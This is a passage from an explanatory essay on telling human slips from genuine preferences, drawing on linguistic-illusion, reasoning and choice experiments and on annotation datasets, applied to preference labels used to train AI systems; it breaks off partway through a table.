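Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, built a full version of this model. They used Wikipedia text to work out which words a reader with limited memory should keep to best predict the next word. The model tended to keep recent words and rare words, and to lose common ones like "that". They trained it on text unrelated to their test sentences, but they still had to choose how many words it kept on average, and they presented results for ten out of a maximum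 of twenty. With nearly perfect memory, the model behaved like standard surprisal theory, and with very little memory it no longer distinguished between the nouns.

In two experiments testing the predictions, people read sentences one word at a time, choosing between the correct next word and an obviously wrong one. In the first, with 100 people, readers reached the final verb about 166 milliseconds faster after "fact" than after "report". In the second, with 200 people, the difference was about 105 milliseconds. Readers were also about 96 milliseconds slower when the previous verb was "annoyed" rather than "cured". A report can annoy a patient but can't cure one, so "cured" makes the false reconstruction less plausible.

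Hahn and colleagues also asked people to finish sentences such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat…". People left out a required verb less often after nouns like "fact" than after nouns like "report", and the same was true in Spanish and German. English grammar requires the verb in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Earlier theories based only on memory or only on expectations didn't predict it.

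A simpler model from Futrell and colleagues addresses the missing-verb illusion, which affects English readers but usually not German ones. Its simulated reader knows the correct grammar but randomly forgets words, so the model explicitly separates competence from performance. The English and German versions have the same memory and differ only in how often relative clauses put the verb last (20% of the time in English, always in German). This difference is enough for the model to produce the illusion in English but not in German.

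Futrell and colleagues also cite a finding that native speakers of German and Dutch experience the illusion when they read English. If practice with their own languages had simply made them better at remembering unfinished clauses, that should have helped in English too. The illusion seems to depend on which patterns readers expect in the language they are reading. But researchers already knew about the difference between English and German when they built this model, so the model's account of it is less impressive than the prediction about "report" and "fact".

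### Predicting a new illusion

Zhang and Gibson used the theory to predict an error that nobody had tested. They started from the illusion with "ever" that appears when people have to judge quickly. In "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment", a reader may swap "the" and "no" in memory. This gives "No authors that the critics recommended", which makes "ever" grammatical.

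People confuse similar words more easily in memory, so pairs of similar words should produce stronger illusions. Zhang and Gibson measured similarity using three language models, which represent words used in similar contexts as similar lists of numbers. "Few" and "many" scored 0.83, "few" and "most" 0.72, and "no" and "the" 0.52. The theory therefore predicted that "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" would fool more people than the original.

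Six experiments without a time limit compared each illusory sentence with an ungrammatical one that had no negative word. The results below use the same kind of scale as the ratings of the Russia sentences, and a positive number indicates an illusion.

| Pair of words | Size of illusion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| few / many | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| few / most | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| few / all | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
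| few / the | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.35 |
| no / all | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| no / many | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.25 |
| no / the (in the few/many experiment) | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.03 |

Only "few/many" and "few/most" met Zhang and Gibson's standard for an illusion, although "few/all" came very close. Across the seven pairs, similarity and the size of the illusion correlated at 0.877. They didn't test this correlation formally because there were so few pairs.

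Another possible explanation is that "few" itself may matter, because all four pairs with "few" in the table produced larger effects than any of the three pairs with "no". "Few", "many" and "most" are also vaguer than "no" and "the". New pairs that were similar but didn't include "few" would help separate these explanations.

Even so, this is a better reason to call a judgment a slip than the fact that the judgment changes when people have more time. Someone who relied on time alone would see people accept the "few/many" sentence without time pressure and might conclude that English allows it. Zhang and Gibson had a theory that gave them reason to expect the error before they collected the ratings, and it also implied that other pairs should produce weaker illusions or none. Any claim that a type of judgment is a slip should likewise come from an account of error that was fixed beforehand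 and also predicts where the error won't occur.

### Overlooking an error or correcting it

People may accept a bad sentence because they have worked out what it should say, or because they haven't read it carefully enough to see a problem. To separate these possibilities, Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, asked people whether they understood a sentence and whether it was correct. Someone who answers "get it, incorrect" has probably noticed the error and repaired it, while someone who answers "get it, correct" has probably missed it. Someone who doesn't get it has taken the words literally.

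The analysis covered 355 people and six kinds of illusion. For five of the six kinds, including the candle, Russia and "ever" sentences, people answered "get it, incorrect" more often than "get it, correct". The exception was sentences like "No test is too difficult to fail". Difficulty doesn't prevent anyone from failing a test, so the sentence makes no sense, but more than 75% of answers to sentences of this type were "get it, correct".

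Paape then modelled each answer as a race between overlooking the error, correcting it and rejecting the sentence. Whichever process finishes first determines the answer. If someone answers "get it, correct" after six seconds, then under the model the other two processes would have taken longer. Response times therefore provide information that the answers alone don't. For example, an error could make people accept a sentence less often by slowing down the process that overlooks it, by speeding up the others, or both. For most of the illusions, Paape found both.

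Overlooking was the fastest process on average, but also the most variable. One group of 100 people also did a logic task, half of them before judging the sentences. Those who did the logic task first gave fewer "get it, incorrect" answers and more of the other two kinds, perhaps because they were too tired to make repairs. An annotator at the end of a long shift might likewise accept or reject responses without working out what is wrong with them.

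The race model predicted answers and times better than a noisy-channel model that Paape built for comparison. This is only weak evidence against noisy-channel models in general, because Paape's model was much simpler and ignored both the size of the repair and how common each type of sentence is. Paape's model also predicted quick rejections and slow repairs better than the race model did.

Zhang and colleagues' more basic objection is to Paape's assumption that people who correct an error will be aware of it, at least when the task asks them to look for errors. The noisy-channel theory describes which interpretation a reader should reach, but doesn't specify how her mind gets there or whether she notices. A reader might restore a missing "to" without realising it and answer "get it, correct". Superficial reading could even be one way the mind approximates Bayes' rule.

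The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If correction can be conscious or unconscious, the theory no longer predicts what people will say when asked whether the sentence is correct. It then depends more on predictions about the strength of illusions, like those for the Russia sentences.

Whether an annotator noticed an error matters more for preference labels than for the noisy-channel theory. An annotator might choose the warm recipe, and the developer might then ask her whether its quantities were right. If she says no, she noticed the error and forgave it. If she says yes, she either overlooked the error or corrected it without noticing, and either way her label was probably a slip.

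### Defining the error and limiting the noise

All these models depend on a prior judgment about which sentences are wrong. Paape notes that linguists broadly agree about most of the illusions, since no variety of English allows a writer to leave out a required verb. "No test is too difficult to fail" is less certain, because some linguists think the pattern is becoming an idiom. If so, the people who answered "get it, correct" were right. The missing-verb sentences are also in some doubt, because deeply nested clauses may not be part of an ordinary reader's grammar. No model of memory can settle these cases, because it has to take the grammar as given.

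Preference labels rarely come with anything like an agreed grammar. Recipes have correct quantities, but there is no correct amount of praise in feedback on a business plan. Without an independent standard, a developer might be tempted to use the majority's preferences as the prior. Suppose 98% of annotators prefer gentle feedback and 5% of choices are slips. If a man chooses the blunt response, the probability that he really prefers gentle feedback is

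(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 72%

The calculation is correct, but it treats any sufficiently rare taste as a probable mistake. The developer can do better by asking him again. If he chooses the blunt response for three different plans and slips are independent, the probability that he really prefers gentle feedback falls below 1%. But slips often aren't independent, as the illusions show, so the developer would also need to know which kinds of response tend to mislead people.

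The noise model can cause just as much trouble. Zhang and Gibson explain the "ever" illusion by saying that readers misremember where "no" was, and its disappearance in longer sentences by saying that readers forget the word altogether. Both explanations may be right, but if some forgetting creates the illusion and more forgetting removes it, the theory has to specify how much is needed for each, because otherwise it could explain either result.

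Researchers also disagree about what people forget. In Hahn and colleagues' model, a word's chance of being remembered depends on the word itself and how long ago it appeared. Xu and Futrell (2026), in *Strategic resource allocation in memory encoding*, propose that people store a word more precisely when it is surprising in its context. People would easily forget a common word in an unexpected place under the first account but remember it well under the second. Xu and Futrell found support for their proposal in natural text, but the results varied considerably between languages.

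Futrell and colleagues acknowledge that the noise model is the main free choice in their theory, though the choice isn't unlimited. For instance, memory of a word can't become more accurate over time unless later words provide new information about it. This constraint rules out some models, but it leaves so many that a developer shouldn't choose one after seeing which labels she would like to discount.

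### A noise model for preference labels

The Bradley–Terry model already includes a simple noise model, β, and some reward-learning methods use more elaborate ones. But to copy the best of the linguistic work, a developer would need a model that predicts which errors annotators will miss and how often. She would have to fit it on cases where she knows the answer, then test it on new ones without changing it.

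She could start by planting equally serious errors in recipes, some easier to find than others. Annotators would choose between recipes as usual, and she would occasionally ask afterwards whether the quantities were right. She should ask rarely, because people who expect the question will check more carefully than they normally do. Suppose they miss 10% of errors in the first line, 30% of those in the middle of a long list, and 60% of those that require a calculation to find.

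Next, she collects ordinary choices between new recipes, where the faulty one is always warmer. To keep the example simple, suppose everyone who misses the error chooses the warm recipe, along with some of those who notice it. If 28% choose it when the error is in the first line, then 20% of those who noticed must have forgiven it, since 10% + 20% × 90% = 28%. She can now predict the other results before looking at them:

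| Location of the error | Missed | Choose the faulty recipe | Share of those choices that are slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 10% | 28% (used to estimate forgiveness) | 36% |
| Middle of a long list | 30% | 44% | 68% |
| Requires a calculation | 60% | 68% | 88% |

These predictions could easily fail. If about 28% of annotators chose the faulty recipe no matter where the error was, the difficulty of finding it would have no effect, and the developer would have no grounds for blaming their choices on missed errors. If the results were near 44% and 68%, she would have good evidence for her model, at least for recipes. She would still need to test it separately on essays or medical advice, where people may miss different things.

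A successful model would also help her see where to be careful. She could reasonably give less weight to labels where the error takes a calculation to find, because most people who chose the faulty recipe hadn't seen it. But when the error is in the first line, nearly two-thirds of the people who chose the recipe had seen the mistake and wanted the recipe anyway.

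## Reasoning and choice experiments: do people disown their own answers?

Researchers can also point out a possible mistake in a person's answer and ask whether they want to take the answer back. Psychologists and economists have done this since the 1960s, mostly with reasoning puzzles and gambles. The method assumes that people have standards they sometimes fail to meet. One philosopher defended that assumption with an argument borrowed from linguistics.

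### Could everyone reason badly?

By the 1970s, psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people make predictable errors about logic and probability. The gambler's fallacy is an older example. After five heads in a row, many people think a fair coin is more likely to land tails. In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* that no experiment on such errors could show that people's underlying competence at reasoning is faulty.

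Cohen thought that philosophers establish the rules of good reasoning by collecting people's intuitions about which particular inferences are sound and organising them into a system. He thought neither natural science nor mathematical proof could establish these rules. A psychologist describing people's competence has to start from the same intuitions, much as a linguist starts from speakers' judgments. The philosopher and the psychologist should therefore arrive at the same rules, in which case people's competence can't fall short of the standard for good reasoning.

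Cohen attributed some of the errors to illusions, which he counted as performance errors, and others to ignorance of mathematics or science. In the remaining experiments, he thought the researchers were mistaken because they had misapplied the right standard or used the wrong one. Even if his argument fails, the possibility of researcher error matters for preference labels, because a label can look odd when the developer has misunderstood what counts as a good answer.

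*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 29 replies alongside Cohen's paper, including ones by Kahneman, Tversky and the philosopher Stephen Stich. Stich had already argued, with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, that bad rules can survive careful reflection. They quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook that presented the gambler's fallacy as a sound principle. If intuition sets the standard, the fallacy is good reasoning for anyone who still finds it convincing after thinking it over. Stich also suspected that people differ in their reasoning competence, which would leave Cohen with either many standards or no clear way to choose one.

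Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason* (1996), argued that the comparison with language fails. The competence of English speakers is the only standard for correct English, but people can all be wrong about probability. A gambler who pays extra to bet on tails after five heads will lose money on average, however sensible the bet seems to him. Stein added that philosophers also use scientific results and general arguments when they decide how people should reason, so their conclusions can differ from untrained intuition.

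Stich and Stein have the stronger argument about reasoning. But Cohen's view is more plausible for preference labels about matters of taste, such as the tone of feedback, because the annotator's considered opinion may be the only standard.

People seem to recognise good reasoning more easily than they produce it. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, notes that people are poor at generating logical conclusions but rather impressive at telling whether a given conclusion is justified. He suggests that they often start with an incomplete picture of the problem. If so, showing people the whole problem next to their answers should help them catch mistakes.

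### Moral grammar

John Rawls compared moral theory with grammar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Speakers can recognise a well-formed sentence without being able to state the rules behind it, and Rawls thought people's sense of justice might be similar. He proposed to study it through "considered judgments", which exclude judgments people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. A developer could similarly filter labels by the conditions in which an annotator judged, regardless of which response she chose. But Rawls also expected people to change some of their considered judgments after seeing which principles they implied, whereas English speakers don't give up a sentence because a linguist's rule excludes it.

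John Mikhail extended the comparison by proposing that people have an unconscious moral grammar. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to stop it by pushing a man into its path. Many can't explain the difference. Mikhail attributes it to unconscious rules that distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. One objection is that such judgments are less stable than a grammar should be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of the cases affected people's answers, even among professional philosophers. Mikhail could call this a performance effect, but he would then need an independent way to tell which order reveals the grammar.

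### Two arguments about a lottery

Economists have argued for decades about whether a famous pair of choices is a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage laid the gambles out as a lottery with 100 tickets, a presentation that Harman (2015) describes:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| A′ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
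| B′ | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A is certain to pay, but prefer B′ to A′ because an 11% chance of winning feels much like a 10% chance and the prize is five times as big. The two decisions differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each decision those tickets pay the same for both gambles. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, such tickets should not affect the choice, so anyone who chooses A should also choose A′.

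Expected utility theory, which assumes that people weight the value of each prize by its probability, gives the same result. Let u be the value someone places on a prize, with u(0) = 0. Choosing A over B means that u(1,000) is greater than 0.10 × u(5,000) + 0.89 × u(1,000). Subtracting 0.89 × u(1,000) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(1,000) > 0.10 × u(5,000)

Choosing B′ over A′ implies exactly the reverse.

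The economist Maurice Allais presented a problem like this to Savage in 1952, and Savage made the inconsistent choices. After thinking it over, he changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, since a cautious person might value certainty for its own sake.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tried to settle the matter by experiment. They asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices, showed them an argument against the position they had taken, and let them choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common response. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed this result with modern methods. In the first of their experiments, 147 people chose between lotteries for real money:

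| First choices | Argument shown | Still on the same side | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle (60 people) | For the principle | 28 | 32 |
| Followed the principle (87 people) | For Allais's view | 54 | 33 |

Humphrey and Kruse presented both the case for the principle and the case for Allais. More than half of the violators changed their minds, but many people who had followed the principle started violating it, and the number of violators went from 60 to 61. If Humphrey and Kruse had presented only the case for the principle, they might have concluded that Savage was right.

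The direction of the violations is more informative. Some people made the opposite pair of choices, B and A′, which neither Savage nor Allais defended. Sixteen people moved from this pattern to following the principle, and only two moved the other way. By contrast, 16 people moved from Allais's pattern to following the principle, and 31 moved the other way. The experiment partly favoured this outcome, because it gave nobody an argument for B and A′. Still, it suggests that people are more willing to give up a choice when they can't think of a good reason for it.

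### Do better reasoners give the textbook answer?

Slovic and Tversky also considered the idea that people who understand a sound principle better should be more willing to accept it. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1999, 2000) used this idea to test whether the textbook answer to a problem is the better one. They checked whether students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gave the textbook answer more often, and whether students moved towards it after reading arguments for both sides.

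On many tasks, the more able students did give the textbook answer more often. For example, they were better at judging whether hard-to-believe conclusions followed logically. But Stanovich and West found that they did no better on problems like this well-known one. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Out of 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue taxis and wrongly report 17 green ones as blue. The textbook probability that the taxi was blue is therefore 12/29, or 41%, but many people say 80%.

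Students who did badly on one task also tended to do badly on others. A lasting limit on how much information someone can handle would produce this pattern, but brief lapses of attention wouldn't.

When a question has a right answer, the choices of more able students are useful evidence of what it is, although those students may also have learned the textbook answer. Higher ability doesn't give a person's values more authority. If annotators with high test scores preferred blunt feedback, that would be no reason to think everyone else secretly preferred it too.

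### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

An experimenter who presents an argument may seem to be telling people what to think. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reduced this problem by confronting people with rules they had already endorsed. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, first decided whether to let various rules make choices for them. Under the transitivity rule, if someone chose lottery A over B and B over C, A would automatically be chosen over C. Participants who turned the rule down would choose between A and C themselves. Since the decision could affect their earnings, participants had a reason to endorse only rules they wanted to follow.

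Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each rule. Reversed transitivity, for example, would mean choosing C over A. Participants who endorsed rules just to please the experimenters, or to avoid the effort of choosing, should have accepted these as well. Participants accepted the ordinary rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 11%.

Next, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had picked choices where people often break the rules. Participants broke rules 30% of the time when they had endorsed them and 24% of the time when they hadn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, so wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help people follow it.

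In the last stage, each participant saw her conflicting choices next to the rule, with an explanation of which choices would have followed it. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave both unchanged.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
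| Don't let a third option reverse a choice between two | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore which outcome two lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't change a choice when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All ordinary rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
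| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistaken choices. That seems fair as a rough estimate, but people also changed their choices to obey a reversed rule in 20% of conflicts, so some may have been deferring to whatever rule they saw. When people left a conflict alone, they may have meant both answers, since someone can accept a rule in general and still want an exception, or they may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise choices for a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be chance. In another version, where turning down a rule cost $1, the share left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

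An online experiment with 500 people, which tested only the rule about mixing lotteries, gave a less encouraging result. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for its reversed version. Those who scored below average on a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the ordinary rule. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If accepting the rule were a sign of understanding it, the better scorers should have favoured it more.

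People who changed their choices also made their first click faster than those who dropped the rule, after 28 seconds rather than 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have felt strongly about the rule or used it to settle choices they had found difficult. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". In that case, the rule may have helped form a preference rather than restore one the participant already had.

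Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, confronted people with their inconsistencies without stating a general rule. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, presenting equivalent choices in different ways. They then showed students where their answers conflicted, broke each inconsistency into steps small enough to be self-evident, and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices fitted almost all the axioms of expected utility theory better. The one exception involved regret, where students' feelings about an outcome depended on what they might have received instead. This is some evidence that the students weren't simply agreeing with every correction. A 2022 version of the study, with 601 students, states its key assumption that reconsidered choices are the better guide to preferences.

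### Why later experiments disagree

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the Ohio data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated each conflict as independent, so participants who broke many rules counted more than others. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues found only two ordinary rules, transitivity and the rule about a third option, for which people were clearly more likely to change their choices than for the reversed version.

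They then tested the rule about a third option on 451 new participants online. People corrected 21% of their violations of the ordinary rule and 7% of their violations of the reversed one, compared with 71% and 17% in Ohio by the same measure. The online difference is real but much smaller. Also, 51% of the online participants had endorsed the reversed rule, compared with 12% in Ohio, so many of them may not have understood what they were endorsing.

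Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who break the rule about mixing lotteries probably reject it. They also suggest that the rules about mixtures are too complicated for people to recognise their own violations. Someone who rejects a rule hasn't made a mistake, but someone who can't follow the explanation may have made one they can't correct. We can't conclude much about the simplest rule, choosing the same way twice, because only seven conflicts involved the reversed version.

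Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment in several ways. They left out the reversed rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look more attractive by comparison. They let participants revise all their choices, including those that already fitted the rules. They also showed some participants what each lottery would pay in the same circumstances, so that people could see what they might regret. One pair looked like this, with prizes in euros:

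| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying 30, but the first has a 62% chance of paying at least 9, compared with 58% for the second. The usual rule therefore favours the first. But someone who takes it has a 20% chance of getting nothing while knowing that the other lottery would have paid 30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

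Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant changed her choices to fit the rule and endorsed the rule at the end. They called it intentional if she kept her choices and didn't endorse the rule. About a quarter of the behaviour they observed consisted of violations they could classify this way, and almost 70% of these were intentional.

The two results are more compatible than they look, because the experiments used different kinds of lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck, who found that about half of violations are mistakes, chose lotteries that tend to lead people into error. Herweg and colleagues, who found that 70% are intentional, chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rule. These figures don't necessarily hold for other choices. Across these experiments, people often stand by a violation when they can defend it, for instance by pointing to certainty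 or regret. The share of odd preference labels that are mistakes will likewise depend on the kind of response, so developers can't estimate it from gambling experiments.

### When there is no earlier preference to recover

Revising an answer can only restore a preference if the person had one to begin with. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), had people choose between a bet with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. This happened in three experiments, whether people named buying or selling prices, and whether they played for real or received an hourly wage.

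Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $45, so both are worth $9 on average. A woman chooses the first bet, but says that it is worth $8 to her and that the second is worth $12. Her answers imply that she prefers the first bet to the second, prefers the second to $8, and values $8 and the first bet equally, so she can't rank all three consistently. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that when people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance of losing, but when they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning.

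It isn't obvious which of her answers is the slip. Slovic (1995) argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences in such cases, using whatever method suits the question. If someone points out the conflict, the woman may lower her price or switch bets. Either change would make her consistent, but it wouldn't show that she had held the new view all along. Some economists treat revised choices as true preferences, and critics accuse them of inventing an inner rational self.

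Annotators could show the same pattern, since some developers ask them to score single responses and others ask them to choose between two. An annotator might give gentle feedback a 7 and blunt feedback a 6 when she reads them separately, but choose the blunt version when she sees them together. She may have been careful both times, because comparing two responses can change what people notice.

Researchers can look for an existing preference by varying how people reach their final answer, such as the order in which they read opposing arguments. If annotators give the same final answer whichever argument they read first, they probably had a standard that the arguments helped them apply, but if they mostly agree with whichever they read last, they probably didn't.

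### A revision test for preference labels

The main advantage of asking annotators to revise their labels is that they decide what counts as an error, rather than the developer or the majority. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* did this when they judged their own explanations. But an annotator may also change a label because she thinks the developer wants her to, because she dislikes looking inconsistent, or because of the last thing she read. A developer can design the test to measure each of these influences.

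She could begin by asking annotators which rules they would trust to choose for them, such as "Prefer the recipe with the right quantities, even if the other is friendlier" or "Prefer feedback that opens gently." She should mix in reversed rules and let annotators write their own, so that they aren't limited to her ideas about what matters. To give them a reason to answer honestly, she could later let each annotator ask the chatbot a question and receive a response chosen either by a rule that annotator trusted or by the annotator's own judgment.

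The annotators would then label ordinary pairs of responses. Some weeks later, each would see the pairs where her label conflicted with a rule she had endorsed, along with some where it didn't. For every pair, she would read one argument for her label and one for the opposite label. She could then change the label, drop the rule, write an exception to it, or leave everything as it was. A random half of the annotators would read the argument for the rule first, and the rest would read it second.

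Suppose annotators changed this share of their conflicting labels to fit the rule:

| Type of rule | Argument for the rule last | Argument for the rule first | Reversed rule, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities before friendliness | 72% | 68% | 10% |
| Gentle openings before blunt ones | 50% | 22% | 15% |

The recipe results would be good evidence of slips, because most annotators take back their labels, the order of the arguments hardly matters, and few annotators change a label to suit a reversed rule. The developer could reasonably give less weight to similar labels from people who never took the test.

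The feedback results are different. The developer assigned the orders at random, so a gap of 28 percentage points means that at least 28% of these labels would have been different if the arguments had come in the other order. Many of these annotators probably have no settled preference about this kind of feedback. Reversing their labels to match the rule would be overcorrection, because it would record the developer's choice of order as the annotators' values. The man who prefers blunt feedback would never have endorsed the gentle rule, so his labels wouldn't appear among these conflicts.

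Labels that annotators decline to change may also be errors. In the gambling experiments, people left conflicts unresolved when they were tired and perhaps when they hadn't understood the explanation. The developer should therefore keep the revision session short and ask annotators to describe the difference between the two responses in their own words. If someone keeps the faulty recipe and can't say what is wrong with it, the choice may still be a mistake.

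Another annotator may explain that the friendly recipe has twice as much parsley as it should, but that this hardly matters. She would still want the correct amount of salt or baking powder. She made no mistake in her label or her rule, though the rule needed an exception for parsley.

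## Annotation records: inconsistency, disagreement and reading behaviour

Revision tests require new experiments, but developers already have large collections of labels, including some from annotators who judged the same item more than once. If an annotator scores a response 90 one day and 20 another, at least one score is a poor guide to what she wants. Neither score is necessarily a performance error, though, because she may never have had a view about the response.

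### Answers without opinions

Political scientists ran into this problem long before AI developers did. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers changed so much that they seemed almost random. Converse argued that people with real opinions, even unusual ones, would have given the same answers each time. He called these unstable views non-attitudes in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

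Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

### Large gaps between similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of non-attitudes in two public datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with AI systems and scored the responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

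The PluriHarms figure is too high as an estimate of error. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was worse. For example, they expected people to be more worried by a question about pupils' personal details than by one about how a school records grades. About 106 of the 240 gaps came from people who gave the worse request a higher harm score, as expected. Their stricter count of 78 observations, or 12%, consists of 47 gaps of more than 30 points between requests that meant the same thing and 31 cases in which someone rated the milder request as clearly more harmful.

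The PRISM figure is harder to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, so some of the other gaps may reflect real differences between responses. But in a check using the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues reported 24,138 inconsistencies among 43,933 pairs, or 55%, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points, which fits the higher rate better. If only a fifth of the gaps had reached 15 points, those gaps would need to average almost 60.

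The clearest evidence is a set of 44 pairs in which the same person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores form three pairs, so this one greeting may account for three of the 44. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the pairs because their scores differed, so the pairs can't show how often people score identical responses consistently.

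### Deciding what merits a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. For each case, a coder considered whether the response was clearly good or bad, whether several reasonable standards might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Confusion about the task | Real but unsettled view |
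|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Overall, they classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes. They take the close match between content and cause as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But the coder had already decided that greetings give people nothing to have a preference about, so inconsistent scores for a greeting were almost certain to be classed as non-attitudes. Someone might really dislike chatbots that act like old friends, and notice it more on some days than others. Statements from the annotators that they had no view would have been better evidence.

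The factual questions are even less clear. One annotator rated the same accurate answer 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. The answer was about burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because nothing about the quality of the answer explains the gap. But most people who ask a factual question want an accurate answer. If this annotator did too, the 15 was probably a slip. She may have misread the answer or moved the slider the wrong way.

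The four cases of confusion, 9% of the total, come closest to slips as Ghafouri and colleagues describe them. In one, the chatbot repeated the user's question, and the same person scored this response 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. Counting the seven factual cases as slips too would raise the share to 25%. The scores can't show which figure is right, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

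They also report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. This makes constant carelessness a less likely explanation, but someone can pass every check and still misread one answer.

### Are harsher annotators more consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to compare annotators. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each annotator's scores within a theme by the variance they would expect in a random group of the same number of that annotator's scores. The ratio is near 0 if an annotator scores everything in a theme alike, and near 1 if the annotator's scores vary as much within themes as they do overall.

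The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Across all annotators, the ratio and the average score correlated at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive.

However, nobody rated the same request twice, so a high ratio doesn't mean that someone contradicted herself. Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm will look more consistent than one who gives a low score to a question about prevention and a high score to a request for instructions, although the second annotator has probably read more carefully.

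The limits of the scale could also make harsh annotators look consistent. A harsh annotator can't go above 100, so her scores for serious requests bunch together. Dividing by her overall variance corrects for this only if her scores bunch equally in every theme. Suppose there are two serious themes and one mild one, with three requests in each. Three annotators agree on how the requests compare, but the lenient one scores everything 40 points lower than the moderate one and the harsh one 30 points higher, except where scores reach the ends of the scale.

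| Annotator | Scores in each serious theme | Scores in the mild theme | Average score | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10, 30, 50 | 0, 0, 10 | 21 | 0.72 |
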